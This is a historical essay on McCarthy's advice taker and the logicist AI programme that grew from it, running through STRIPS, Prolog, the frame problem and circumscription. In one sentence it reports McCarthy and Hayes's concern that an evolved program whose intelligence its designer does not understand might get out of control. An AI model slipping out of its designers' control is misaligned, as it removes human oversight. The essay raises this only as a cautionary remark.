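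Filing facts under the goals they serve is plausible for an airport trip, but it fits badly with McCarthy's reasons for preferring declarative sentences. A sentence can be used for any purpose, but this kind of filing requires the purposes to be anticipated. In *The Advice Taker Revisited*, McCarthy (2003) gave the example that colliding objects make a noise, a fact that helps both in making a noise and in designing a quiet car. If the machine has filed the fact only under wanting to make a noise, it may not find it when it has to design the car.

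### What happens after the walk

Suppose the machine obeys sentence 24, walks to the car and records that it has done so. Premise 12 then gives at(I, car), which is true. But at(I, desk) is still on the list, because deduction only adds sentences. The machine can therefore deduce sentence 24 again and get a second order to walk from the desk to the car, though it is already at the car.

The advice taker gets no order to drive, because premise 16 covers only plans with at least two actions and only one is left. McCarthy had noticed this gap, and wrote that a single action would have to count as a one-step program but that he had not yet worked out the details.

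Since the machine could obey orders to move sentences between lists, a designer could add a rule that removes the old location after every trip. But the drive also makes at(car, home) false, and in a larger example each action might change many facts. The machine would also have to remove any conclusions based on those facts. As Sandewall points out, a machine that reasons forward continuously needs "truth maintenance" if some of its conclusions hold only by default. It must record the reasons for each conclusion so that it can withdraw the conclusion when those reasons no longer hold.

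In *Circumscription*, McCarthy later described the 1958 program as performing an act, which creates a new situation, and then deciding again what to do. But the 1958 sentences had no way to refer to situations. By 1963 he was writing "I am at home" with an extra argument for the situation in which it is true. In *Axioms for the airport problem* (1983), an update of the example, premise 1 became holds(at(I, desk), s0), where s0 is the starting situation. That sentence stays true after the walk because it is only about s0.

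### The objections at Teddington

The philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel spoke first in the *Discussion of the Paper*. He began by saying that the paper belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas", which the statistician I. J. Good had recently proposed. Akman (1995), in *V. Lifschitz, ed., Formalizing Common Sense*, calls the debate heated.

Bar-Hillel complained of unclear philosophical assumptions but said he had no time to discuss them. McCarthy agreed that he had left assumptions unstated, but replied that anyone who programs a computer to learn from experience builds in an epistemology, or theory of knowledge. He hoped that working programs would eventually turn epistemology into a branch of applied mathematics. Akman regards the 1963 memo as a further answer to Bar-Hillel's complaint.

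Bar-Hillel objected that "at" is not transitive. He took it to mean something like "right next to", and if A is next to B and B is next to C, A need not be next to C. Otherwise everything would be next to everything else. McCarthy replied that he was using "at" as a convenient label, not formalizing the English word. The label stood for the relation between a place and a smaller place within it, which is transitive.

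The reply answers the objection as Bar-Hillel put it. None of the eight steps uses premise 6 or 7, although the search for a place containing both the desk and the airport appears to need them. Bar-Hillel was still right to be suspicious, because the premises allow the conclusion that a man in his car can drive from his home to his desk. The desk is at home and home is in the county, so by transitivity the desk is in the county, and the driving rule then applies. The fault is in premise 9, which assumes that a car can reach every place within a drivable place.

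Bar-Hillel said that many of the "other 23 steps" were at least as questionable, but he did not go through them. Premise 14 is a good candidate for one of these. In standard logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. So if I have not whistled, "if I have whistled, I am at the airport" is true, and premise 14 then makes whistling a way to get to the airport. The advice taker probably can't reach this conclusion, because the sixteen premises contain no "not", but a machine that could reason about what it had not done could reach it.

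Bar-Hillel found it incredible that sound deduction could lead to "Walk from your desk to your car!", since a taxi might be cheaper, or the man might do better to cancel the flight. McCarthy answered that he intended the logic to be faultless, although nobody could guarantee the premises. He was right that the order follows, since under premise 16 the machine should start on any plan that leads to something wanted. But that premise gives the machine no way to choose between such plans.

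The same problem arises even without a taxi. By premise 8, the man can walk from his desk to his desk. By premises 12 and 14, this walk leads from being at the desk to being at the desk. Premise 15 allows the machine to put the walk in front of the plan in sentence 23, and premise 16 then gives do(go(desk, desk, walking)). The machine can therefore derive a pointless walk from the sixteen premises as validly as the useful one. McCarthy's general reply, that he had not meant the model to reflect the real world, does not answer this objection, because the fault is inside the model.

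Bar-Hillel objected that the example left out time, although the right action depends on when the man is at his desk, when he has to be at the airport, how far away it is and how fast his car goes. McCarthy had left time out deliberately because he thought a proper treatment would need the theory of the real numbers, which mathematicians developed only in the nineteenth century and which could hardly be part of common sense. At Teddington he treated this objection too as a complaint about realism. That is a fair answer about distances and speeds, but the objection still stands because the trouble after the walk comes from not distinguishing before from after.

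Bar-Hillel objected that the example was too simple, and that McCarthy would have to increase the argument's complexity by many orders of magnitude to make it sound. McCarthy accepted that practical problems would need a more complex model. But he held that the conceptual difficulties already arise in the small example, and that solving them would make it easy to add complexity. The failure after the walk supports the first half of this claim, because it arises with only two actions and a handful of facts.

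Selfridge attacked from the opposite side. He said he had never heard of anyone drawing correct conclusions from correct premises, and added that he meant this seriously. He argued that deductive logic is not sacred, that people have to arrive at it as they arrive at anything else, and that many get along well without it. His criticism was that McCarthy "assumes deductive logic, whereas in fact that is something to be concocted". He thought people should judge the program by whether it worked and, since it did not work yet, by whether small changes could make it work.

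Bar-Hillel protested that this defence was irrelevant if McCarthy still wanted faultless deduction. Selfridge replied that he was defending only McCarthy, not his programme, and added that a technical objection does not make an idea half-baked. McCarthy asked whether "programme" meant a bunch of cards or a project one gets money for.

McCarthy's only answer to Selfridge was that he intended the logic to be faultless, which restates the assumption Selfridge had questioned. Selfridge's point was good by McCarthy's own standards, because McCarthy had asked for a system that could improve everything except its most routine behaviour, and the advice taker could not change its rule of inference. McCarthy could have said that he was working first on a machine that can be told things, and that learning would come later.

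### Picking the relevant facts out of millions

The decisive question, according to Bar-Hillel, was how a machine that somehow had "countless millions of facts" in memory would pick out the ones it needed as premises. McCarthy had left this question for another paper, and Bar-Hillel thought this quite right for a half-baked idea.

He also asked what McCarthy meant by saying that the premises would already be in memory. If the point was only that a machine needs human knowledge to behave like a human, he said, it was hardly worth making. McCarthy replied that he was explaining why he had not used premises such as "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport". Each pair of places would need its own sentence, so n places would need n(n−1)/2 sentences, or 499,500 for 1,000 places in the county. Nobody has all of those in memory, so it would be cheating to give them to the machine. With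 the driving rule, the machine needs only 1,000 sentences, each saying that one place is in the county, plus one saying that the county is drivable.

This reply fully answers the question about memory, and it illustrates well why McCarthy wanted general rules. But it does not answer the decisive question of how the machine finds the right sentences among everything else it knows. Replacing half a million sentences with a thousand only reduces the number it has to search through.

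Bar-Hillel then overstated his case by saying that no program could, for any given problem, divide all the facts in the universe into relevant and irrelevant ones. People can't do that either, and they don't need to, since it is enough to find some useful facts in time. McCarthy's search through property lists did not attempt this. Bar-Hillel also argued that there was no reason to expect machines to do what many people find difficult. But programs were already proving theorems that many people would find difficult, and McCarthy had chosen the airport trip because people find it easy.

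Bar-Hillel's main point still holds, and it counts against McCarthy's view that the conceptual difficulties all appear in the small example. Nearly every one of the sixteen premises is relevant to the trip, so even a very bad method of selecting premises would do well. Selection becomes difficult only when the memory also holds a great many facts unrelated to the trip.

The deductions soon proved manageable. By 1964 Fischer Black had a program that could do all of McCarthy's advice-taker problems, according to a thesis by Daniel Bobrow quoted in HOPL's *STUDENT*, an entry in an online history of programming languages. The 1963 memo added an example in which a monkey must move a box to reach some bananas. McCarthy proved that the monkey can get them, but he expressly set aside the question of how a monkey, or anyone else, might find the solution.

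In a Stanford memo, *The Advice Taker and GPS*, Huberman (1965) found that people had done little work on how the machine should choose its deductions. She suggested working backwards from the goal with the General Problem Solver, a program by Newell, Shaw and Simon, so that the machine would make a deduction only when it needed one. If every attempt failed, the machine would try to deduce the missing information and, as a last resort, ask for advice. This is a sensible way to limit the search, but her worked example was again the monkey and the bananas, described in ten short sentences. She noted that it required no deductions and that all the information was present. The example therefore could not test whether the method would find a few relevant facts among millions.

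McCarthy concentrated on which facts a machine needs and how to express them. Akman reviewed seventeen of McCarthy's papers from almost three decades and found only one that could be said to deal with finding solutions efficiently. In 2003 McCarthy listed the ideas from the advice taker that researchers had taken up, including using logic to state facts and to represent the effects of actions. He put heuristics for a particular subject, expressed as declarative sentences, among the ideas "not much used". He had expected these sentences to guide the machine to its premises.

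## How the proposal became a research programme

McCarthy never wrote the advice taker himself. In "Generality in Artificial Intelligence", he recalled that people received the 1958 idea well but that very few tried to implement it in the next few years. He spent most of his own time on what he considered preliminary projects, mainly LISP. His main reason for not building the program was that he first wanted to learn how to express common-sense knowledge in logic, which he was still working on in 1986. He added that he might be discouraged if nonlogical approaches were having significant success in achieving generality. Other researchers built programs that each kept a different part of the proposal.

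### LISP and the first attempts

The advice taker was one of the reasons for creating LISP. McCarthy wrote in *Recursive Functions of Symbolic Expressions and Their Computation by Machine, Part I*, the 1960 paper that introduced the language, that his group at MIT had designed it for experiments with the advice taker. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a progress report from the same year, McCarthy and Minsky explained that writing a program to test an idea took far too long, so most of the group's effort was going into better ways of communicating with a computer. One was the advice taker, which people would instruct partly in declarative sentences, and the other was LISP, in which the group would program it.

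Some details of LISP reflect this purpose. An expression starts with its operation, as in (PLUS X Y), and a universal statement starts with ALL. McCarthy explained in *History of Lisp* (1979) that a program usually has to identify the main operation before it can decide what to do next. LISP also included the advice taker's property lists from the first version. But LISP has no rule of inference. It offers a convenient way to store (at I desk), and a programmer has to write the part that draws conclusions. Researchers with no interest in logic could therefore use LISP just as well, and many did.

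By 1960 Minsky had begun programming a version of the advice taker with Stephen Russell, who had written the first LISP interpreter. They started with routines for goals and subgoals. But McCarthy later said the main early attempt was the program in the 1964 Harvard thesis of Fischer Black, who afterwards became famous for a formula for pricing stock options. The program took formal statements and deduced answers to questions. According to Bobrow in HOPL, its deductive system was equivalent to propositional logic. This probably means that it replaced variables with names and did not reason about "all" or "some" directly. McCarthy thought most daily activity involves only reasoning of this kind, which makes the limitation less serious.

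### Separating the facts from the search

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) gave a reason for working on the facts first by dividing intelligence into two parts. The epistemological part is a representation of the world from which the solution to a problem follows. The heuristic part is the mechanism that finds the solution and decides what to do. A map of a maze contains everything a visitor needs to get out, but the visitor still has to find the route. McCarthy and Hayes thought most AI research until then had gone into the heuristic part, and they devoted their paper entirely to the epistemological part.

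To show what the epistemological part looks like alone, McCarthy and Hayes imagined a "Missouri program", whose motto is "Show me". A person gives it a step-by-step proof that some action will achieve its goal, so the program does no searching. It checks the steps and, if they are correct, carries out the action.

A researcher can run the same test with pencil and paper by checking whether the right action follows from the premises. If it doesn't, the premises need more work, because no search procedure will derive the action, however fast the computer. McCarthy's argument about the airport was in effect such a test. It followed from his premises that the man should go to his car, but not that he should drive it.

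This division has a weakness, because facts can pass the test and still be useless in practice if a machine never finds the proof among everything else it could deduce. McCarthy and Hayes acknowledged that the two parts interact, and proposed calling a representation "heuristically adequate" if it can also express the reasoning that leads to the solution, but they hardly developed the idea. Bar-Hillel's question about how to pick the relevant facts out of millions therefore remained unanswered. They also conceded that ordinary language cannot express what people know about recognising a particular face.

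They mentioned that letting programs evolve by mutation in a demanding environment would avoid all these philosophical problems, but they considered this dangerous, because a program whose intelligence its designer did not understand "might get out of control".

### Green's question answerer

Cordell Green, a doctoral student at Stanford, worked on the search. Green (1969), in *The Application of Theorem Proving to Question-Answering Systems*, said he owed McCarthy a great debt for the advice-taker approach. His program, QA3, took facts and questions in predicate logic and returned answers that followed from the facts. It relied on resolution, a rule of inference that J. A. Robinson published in 1965. To prove a statement by resolution, a program assumes the statement is false and looks for a contradiction.

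Green extended the method so that a proof also produces the thing the user asked for. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, illustrated this with a robot that can go from any place to any other. In slightly simplified notation, QA3 would have two sentences:

- at(robot, a, s₀): the robot is at a in the starting state s₀.
- at(robot, x, s) → at(robot, y, goto(x, y, s)): if the robot is at x in state s, it will be at y in the state that results from going there.

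The user asks whether there is a state in which the robot is at c, and the program assumes there is none. By the second sentence, a robot at any place x in any state s could go to c. The assumption therefore implies that the robot is never anywhere, which contradicts the first sentence when x is a and s is s₀. The program substitutes these values and gets the state goto(a, c, s₀), which answers the question and also serves as a plan to go from a to c, beginning in the starting state.

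Green tested QA3 on questions from earlier programs. One of these was SIR, which Raphael (1964) wrote at MIT to answer questions in simple English. SIR used word associations and property lists, with a separate subroutine for each type of question. Adding a new relation usually meant changing code throughout the program, and Raphael had proposed a more formal system to fix this. QA3 answered nearly all of SIR's questions, except those that depended on a special rule for exceptions. It also answered all 23 questions in another test set, including 16 that DEDUCOM, one of the best earlier systems, could not answer.

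Users could extend QA3's abilities by adding facts, as McCarthy had hoped, but the program fell short of his proposal in how it took advice about searching. Green listed five ways in which new information might change a program, from answering one new question to changing the program's strategies, and only the first two worked in QA3 in practice. A user who wanted a radically different strategy had to know LISP and rewrite parts of the code, the same complaint McCarthy had made about the Geometry Program in 1958.

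QA3 was also slow, taking 74 seconds on the monkey and bananas problem, which Green blamed mainly on the computer and its version of LISP. A more serious limitation was that the program "becomes inundated" when it has too many possibly relevant facts. One medical experiment used 300 clauses, the form that sentences take in resolution, and these make 44,850 pairs. Most pairs do not combine, but each new conclusion is added to the pool and can combine with others. A faster computer would only postpone this growth. The experiment did suggest suitable drugs, but it needed special treatment for finite sets, and Green concluded that large collections of facts would need their own fast retrieval methods.

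### STRIPS and the robot Shakey

Green did this work at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), where a team was building a mobile robot. *STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) describes the robot as a cart about the size of a small refrigerator, with a television camera, a range-finder and touch-sensitive feelers. It rolled between rooms and pushed boxes. The team called the robot Shakey because its camera shook so much.

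The robot needed plans, and Nilsson and Fikes thought QA3 was a poor way to find them because it combined two kinds of search in a single large proof. It had to search possible states of the world for one that satisfied the goal, and also search for a proof that something was true in a particular state. They called the result "gross inefficiency". QA3 also needed extra sentences about everything an action leaves unchanged.

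Their program STRIPS separates the two searches. Given a description of the starting state in predicate logic, a goal, and a list of operators representing the robot's possible actions, it returns a sequence of operators. Each operator has a precondition, a list of facts to delete, and a list of facts to add. QA3 still does the proofs, but only within one state at a time. To choose an operator, STRIPS identifies what is missing for the goal, looks for an operator that adds it, and makes that operator's precondition the next goal. This strategy came from the General Problem Solver.

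Nilsson and Fikes worked through an example in which the robot is at a, box B is at b and box C is at c. The goal is to have B at k and C anywhere except c.

| Operator | Facts deleted | Facts added |
|---|---|---|
| goto(a, c) | robot at a | robot at c |
| push(C, c, b) | robot at c; C at c | robot at b; C at b |
| push(B, b, k) | robot at b; B at b | robot at k; B at k |

At first STRIPS leaves open where the robot should push C. It chooses the destination only when the next step requires the robot to be next to B, which saves a separate trip.

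The delete lists would have prevented the advice taker's trouble after the walk, when "I am at my desk" stayed on its list. STRIPS also recorded which basic facts each conclusion depended on, so that it could remove outdated conclusions, such as that two boxes are next to each other. McCarthy objected that users had to choose their facts carefully to avoid contradictions. Fikes and Nilsson later agreed that their solution was "vague and flawed", and explained that they had wanted an effective planner and had no logical theory that would work.

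Shakey also had to handle plans that went wrong. After each action, a monitoring program checked whether the goal had already been reached. If not, it looked for the latest point in the plan from which the remaining steps would still work. The robot could then skip unnecessary steps or repeat failed ones, and it made a new plan only when no such point existed.

STRIPS assumed that actions were instantaneous and that only the robot's actions changed the world. Despite these simplifications, its framework became the basis of most research on automatic planning for many years. Search remained a problem. With ten possible actions at each step, there are ten billion sequences of ten actions, and a planner needs good guidance to avoid trying most of them. In STRIPS this guidance came from procedures and scoring rules in the code, whereas McCarthy had wanted it to come from sentences that a teacher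 could add.

### Prolog

Robert Kowalski, who was working on theorem proving at Edinburgh, controlled the search by restricting the language to Horn clauses, which are facts and rules with only one conclusion. He treated each rule as a procedure. The rule "B if A₁ and A₂" is a logical statement, but a computer can also use it as an instruction to prove B by proving A₁ and then A₂. Alain Colmerauer and his colleagues in Marseille developed the programming language Prolog along these lines in the early 1970s.

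A Prolog user supplies facts and rules, followed by a question. In a notation close to English, a small program might be:

1. in(desk, home)
2. in(home, county)
3. inside(x, y) if in(x, y)
4. inside(x, z) if in(x, y) and inside(y, z)

If the user asks what the desk is inside, Prolog returns "home" and then "county". It tries the rules from top to bottom and the conditions from left to right, and it backs up when it reaches a dead end. If the programmer puts rule 4 above rule 3 and swaps rule 4's two conditions, the sentences mean the same as before, but Prolog never returns an answer. This is because, to show that one thing is inside another, it first tries to show that something else is, and so on without end.

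McCarthy saw an advantage in declarative sentences because their order matters much less. QA3 preserved this advantage, since Green found that the order of the facts did not affect which questions it could answer. Prolog gave up some of it for speed and a predictable search. McCarthy called Prolog "a local optimum" because it can express a good deal and a machine can still run it directly. Kowalski and his colleagues expressed the British Nationality Act as a logic program, and Japan based its Fifth Generation computer project of the 1980s on logic programming.

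### Stanford, MIT and the people in between

McCarthy left MIT for Stanford in 1962. In the Computer History Museum interview, he gave mainly practical reasons for the move. MIT was stalling on his plan for time-sharing, which would let many people use one computer at once, and Stanford offered him a full professorship.

McCarthy and Minsky also differed intellectually. The 1958 paper described the advice taker as a joint project with Minsky, but noted that he was not responsible for the paper's views. In a footnote added in 1996, McCarthy called the idea of a joint project wishful thinking and said that Minsky's approach to AI had been quite different. The hope had some basis in 1958, since Minsky did start programming a version. But his MIT laboratory later became a centre of opposition to logic, and many of its researchers preferred to represent knowledge as procedures.

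Historians and sociologists of science had begun to study these groups by the 1980s. In *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield*, a draft review of one collection of such studies, McCarthy (1988) mostly complained about errors. He agreed with James Fleck's chapter that the American pioneers met early, formed lasting research groups and became the field's authorities, though he found it hard to see how it could have been otherwise. He also argued that the scientific establishment had little to do with their success. Much of the money came from ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, where the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider ran a new office for computing. McCarthy's own experience suggests that this funding gave researchers considerable freedom, though he was an interested party. When he wanted an administrator for his Stanford laboratory, an ARPA official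 agreed that he needed one because he had never submitted a quarterly progress report.

Corporate support was less reliable. McCarthy had expected IBM to pursue AI vigorously, but it dropped the subject in 1959. He attributed this partly to public relations and recalled that IBM preferred the term "data processing machines", which would frighten customers less than "computers".

The logical tradition spread through a few people and places. Raphael moved from MIT to SRI and supervised Green there. David Luckham, who had worked on LISP at MIT, was at Stanford by the time Green thanked him. In 1969 the Edinburgh volume *Machine Intelligence 4* included papers by Green and by McCarthy and Hayes. Green presented more of his work that year at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Washington.

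Progress was still slow. In his lecture notes *My Philosophy of Research in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1988) wrote that his idea had met with immediate respect but that others had pursued it only sporadically for about 20 years. He blamed his own inadequacies, and added that many people had taken up the approach in the previous ten years. The difficulties with QA3 and STRIPS suggest another reason, which is that researchers who wanted a working program soon found they had to give up part of the logic.

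### Symbolic AI without logic

Much of symbolic AI did not use logic in McCarthy's sense, although people often treat "symbolic AI" as another name for his programme. A program can manipulate symbols without holding facts as sentences or drawing inferences from them.

The General Problem Solver turned one expression into another by applying rules. McCarthy thought it failed as a general method because most of the knowledge needed to solve problems cannot be represented in a simple way by such rules. He was applying his 1958 argument about simple representation to another symbolic system. Newell and Simon also developed production systems, in which rules link a pattern to an action. These are closer to logic, but their facts contain no variables, and in most of them only a programmer can add rules. Many expert systems of the 1980s were production systems, including descendants of MYCIN, a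 medical program. Minsky's frames described typical situations with blanks to fill in, and Roger Schank's scripts described typical sequences of events, such as a meal in a restaurant.

Because of this difference, neither the commercial success of some expert systems nor their later decline did much to confirm or refute McCarthy's argument. He suggested that anyone interested in which approaches were popular should classify and count doctoral theses and conference papers.

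### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal logic is widely used today, mostly where people can state the facts exactly. The core of the database language SQL is close to predicate logic in another notation. Engineers check computer chip designs with programs that solve problems in propositional logic, and many planning programs still describe each action by the facts it adds and deletes.

Mathematics is another such area. *Artificial Intelligence*, an MIT report by McCarthy, Minsky and Rochester from April 1959, announced that work had started on a program to check proofs in predicate logic. By 1960 McCarthy hoped that writing a proof for a machine would take little more work than writing an informal one, and sometimes less. The writer would be able to leave any calculation to the machine, however complicated, and to supply a procedure that generates the proof instead of the proof itself.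 Proof-checking systems now use the same idea.

McCarthy wanted above all to prove that computer programs were correct, so that nobody would need to debug them by running test cases. The 1960 report includes a small example. A function f(n, m, p) returns p if m equals n, and otherwise returns f(n, m + 1, (m + 1)p). The claim is that f(n, m, p) = (n!/m!)p, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. When m equals n, both sides are p. Otherwise, applying the claim to the right-hand side gives

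(n!/(m + 1)!) × (m + 1)p = (n!/m!)p

which is what the claim requires. The result holds for every input on which the program stops, while a test would cover only one input at a time.

Researchers in Australia partly fulfilled this hope in 2009, when they completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. They found and fixed bugs while doing so. Such proofs cover only the properties that someone has stated, so they reduce the need for testing but don't eliminate it.

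AI systems now also find proofs and write them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems this way. In 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

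Lean, much like the Missouri program, is used here to check proofs found by other means, although its logic is richer than McCarthy's. A language model now does the search that overwhelmed QA3, using guidance learned in training about what to try next. McCarthy had expected a machine to get this guidance from declarative sentences. So these proofs support his view that logic is a good language for exact knowledge, but not his plan for the heuristics.

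They also provide little evidence about everyday reasoning. Lean could check that a man can drive to the airport if his car is at home and a few general rules hold, but not whether the car is there or whether the rules cover a flat battery. In mathematics, a theorem that follows from the axioms still follows after someone adds another axiom. In everyday reasoning, new information can undo a conclusion, and the man may have to withdraw his if he turns the key and the car doesn't start.

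## Changing facts and exceptions

When the man at home finds that his battery is flat, he acquires one new belief and calls a taxi. In "Generality in Artificial Intelligence", McCarthy recalled that in 1958 small changes in behaviour had seemed to him usually to correspond to small changes in beliefs about the world, which requires a system that represents its beliefs explicitly. But if a machine stores its beliefs as sentences, adding a belief is a small change only if it takes about one new sentence. This was hardest to achieve for beliefs about actions, because a single new action could require dozens of sentences and useful rules had more exceptions than anyone could list.

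### Situations as objects

The notation that McCarthy began to use in 1963, in which sentences can refer to situations, became the situation calculus. Its basic formula is

s′ = result(e, s)

Here s is a situation (the state of the world at one moment), e is an event such as an action, and s′ is the situation that results when e occurs in s. Similarly, color(A, s) is the colour of block A in situation s.

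McCarthy's 1986 example has blocks that a robot can move and paint. The symbols ∧ and ¬ mean "and" and "not", and a place is clear when nothing is on it. Two axioms describe what the actions do:

- clear(top(x), s) ∧ clear(l, s) ∧ ¬tooheavy(x) → loc(x, result(move(x, l), s)) = l
- color(x, result(paint(x, c), s)) = c

In words, if nothing is on top of x, location l is clear, and x is not too heavy, then x is at l after the robot moves it there. After the robot paints x colour c, x has colour c.

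Suppose the robot paints A red and then moves it to the table. Anyone would say that A is still red, but these two axioms do not imply it, because the axiom about moving concerns only location. McCarthy therefore added four "frame axioms", which state what each action leaves unchanged:

| Frame axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| color(y, result(move(x, l), s)) = color(y, s) | Moving a block changes no colours. |
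| y ≠ x → loc(y, result(move(x, l), s)) = loc(y, s) | Moving a block leaves the others where they are. |
| loc(x, result(paint(y, c), s)) = loc(x, s) | Painting a block changes no locations. |
| y ≠ x → color(x, result(paint(y, c), s)) = color(x, s) | Painting a block leaves the colours of the others alone. |

With these, A's colour after the move is the same as before it, red. But the six axioms still do not imply that the robot can move A after painting it, because the top of A has to be clear and none of them implies that painting leaves it clear. A designer would have to add another frame axiom, or define "clear" in terms of where the blocks are.

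The notation is also limited to events that happen one at a time and each produce a complete new situation. It does not cover continuous change or simultaneous events.

### The frame problem

The frame problem is how to say what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unaffected fact. It came up in 1969, in an attempt to prove that one person could telephone another. The proof failed until it included the premise that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. McCarthy later remarked that people had used the term "frame problem" in various ways, but that he had used it first.

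The number of frame axioms grows quickly. If a machine represents 20 actions and 50 features of the world, and each action changes exactly one feature, then each action leaves the other 49 unchanged. The machine needs 20 axioms for the changes and 20 × 49 = 980 frame axioms.

A computer can easily store 980 sentences, but extending the list is difficult. A 21st action that changes one feature needs one axiom for its effect and 49 for the features it leaves unchanged. The machine therefore needs 50 sentences to represent "the robot can also polish blocks", which a person holds as a single belief. A new feature may need a frame axiom for every existing action. McCarthy worried that if people can always add more actions and features, nobody ever finishes describing any action.

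Many frame axioms are also not quite true. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, considered the axiom that someone who is awake is still awake after eating breakfast. They called it somewhat arbitrary and noted that it would occasionally be false. STRIPS needed no frame axioms because it removed the facts on an action's delete list and kept all others. But this rule was a convention in the program, and the machine could not reason about it or make exceptions to it.

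### The qualification problem

Rules about the effects of actions also have exceptions, as do rules about almost anything else. McCarthy's example was an axiom that birds can fly. A careful axiom might exclude penguins and dead birds, but someone can then think of a bird whose feet are set in concrete, and so on without end. The qualification problem is how to state a useful rule when its exceptions cannot all be listed.

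In ordinary logic, a rule that leaves out its exceptions can produce a contradiction. If a machine holds that all birds fly, that Pip is a bird and that Pip does not fly, its beliefs contradict each other, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction. If the rule lists its exceptions, the machine must rule out each one before it can conclude that Pip flies. It must prove that Pip is not a penguin, is not dead and has no concrete on its feet, and it usually has not been given the facts to do so.

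McCarthy (1980), in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, used a well-known puzzle to show how numerous and far-fetched exceptions can be. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A "dunce" proposes that they walk upstream to a bridge. Told that the puzzle mentions no bridge, he answers, "Well, they don't say there isn't a bridge". After someone rules out bridges, he suggests a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When he hears the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

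Nothing the dunce says conflicts with the text of the puzzle, so ordinary deduction cannot refute him. McCarthy thought it would be cheating to add a sentence saying that the boat is the only way across and that nothing can go wrong with it, because people don't need it to solve the puzzle. He also rejected the reply that a bridge can be ruled out as improbable. He argued that people settle on the normal reading before they have thought of bridges or sea monsters, so they cannot have reached it by comparing probabilities.

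### Assuming as few exceptions as possible

Ordinary deduction is monotonic, meaning that new premises never undo a conclusion. In an everyday example from Hanks and McDermott, a student who typically meets an adviser on Thursdays expects a meeting next Thursday, but drops that expectation on hearing that the adviser will be out of town all week. Such reasoning is nonmonotonic, and several researchers began to formalise it in the late 1970s.

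McCarthy's method was circumscription. It uses a predicate "ab", short for "abnormal", that stands for all the exceptions at once:

bird(x) ∧ ¬ab(x) → flies(x)

By this rule, every bird that is not abnormal flies. A designer can add exceptions later, such as penguin(x) → ab(x). The machine then assumes that the only abnormal things are those that must be abnormal given its other facts.

The precise definition of circumscription uses models. A model of some sentences is a way the world could be that makes them all true. A model is minimal if no other model's set of abnormal things is a proper subset of its own. Circumscription lets the machine conclude whatever is true in every minimal model.

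Suppose Pip and Quill are birds and Quill is a penguin. Quill is abnormal in every model, but Pip is abnormal only in some, so in every minimal model Pip is normal and flies. Then someone adds that Pip's feet are set in concrete and that such birds are abnormal. Pip is now abnormal in every model, so the machine can no longer conclude that Pip flies, even though nobody has edited the rule about birds.

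In the puzzle, circumscription leads to the conjecture that there is no bridge and that nothing prevents the use of the boat. McCarthy wrote that circumscription seems to be a rule of inference in puzzles, "while in life it is a rule of conjecture". Someone who met six such people by a real river would only hypothesize that there was no bridge.

McCarthy rewrote the axioms for the blocks in this style. An action can be normal in one respect and abnormal in another, so he gave each respect, or "aspect", a number. These are the axioms for location:

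1. ¬ab(aspect1(x, e, s)) → loc(x, result(e, s)) = loc(x, s)
2. ab(aspect1(x, move(x, l), s))
3. ¬ab(aspect3(x, l, s)) → loc(x, result(move(x, l), s)) = l

By axiom 1, everything stays where it is, whatever happens, unless something about the case is abnormal. Axiom 2 makes moving a block an abnormal case. By axiom 3, the block reaches its destination unless something about the move is abnormal. Three similar axioms cover colour. No axiom has to state that painting doesn't change locations, because this follows by circumscription. Fifty general rules of persistence, one for each feature, and 20 exceptions, one for each action, replace the 980 frame axioms. Adding a new condition also takes only one sentence, such as tooheavy(x) → ab(aspect3(x, l, s)).

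That sentence leaves a gap, however. If a block is too heavy, axiom 3 no longer implies that it reaches l. But axiom 2 still counts every attempted move as an exception to axiom 1, so nothing implies that the block stays where it was either, and the axioms don't determine where it is after the attempt.

Changing axiom 2 so that it applies only to normal moves is an obvious repair, but it causes trouble with ordinary blocks. The machine could assume that the move is normal, which makes the change of location an exception to persistence, or that the move is abnormal, in which case the block may stay put and persistence has no exception. Each assumption involves one abnormality, so minimising abnormalities does not rule out either one.

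### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott, who worked at Yale, found a simple story in which the same difficulty arises. A person is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots the person. There are four axioms, in which holds(f, s) means that the fact f is true in situation s:

1. holds(alive, S0)
2. holds(loaded, result(load, s))
3. holds(loaded, s) → ab(alive, shoot, s) ∧ holds(dead, result(shoot, s))
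4. holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, e, s) → holds(f, result(e, s))

Under Axiom 3, shooting someone with a loaded gun kills them, which is an exception to the rule that people stay alive. Axiom 4 is the general rule that facts persist. No axiom gives waiting any effect, so the gun should stay loaded and the shot should kill the person.

The machine gets this result by working forward in time and assuming that each step is normal where it can. The person stays alive during the loading and the waiting, and the gun stays loaded during the waiting. The shot then kills the person, and this death is the only abnormality.

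The machine can also start at the end and assume that the person stays alive through the shot, since people normally stay alive. Axiom 3 then implies that the gun was not loaded at that moment. But it was loaded just after the loading, so it must have become unloaded during the wait, which is the only abnormality in this version.

| Situation | Expected version | Unexpected version |
|---|---|---|
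| S0, at the start | alive | alive |
| S1, after loading | alive, loaded | alive, loaded |
| S2, after waiting | alive, loaded | alive, not loaded |
| S3, after shooting | dead | alive |
| The one exception | The person does not stay alive through the shot | The gun does not stay loaded through the wait |

Every model has at least one exception, and neither of these sets of exceptions contains the other, so both models are minimal. Circumscription supports only what is true in all minimal models, so the machine can conclude only that the person is either alive or dead.

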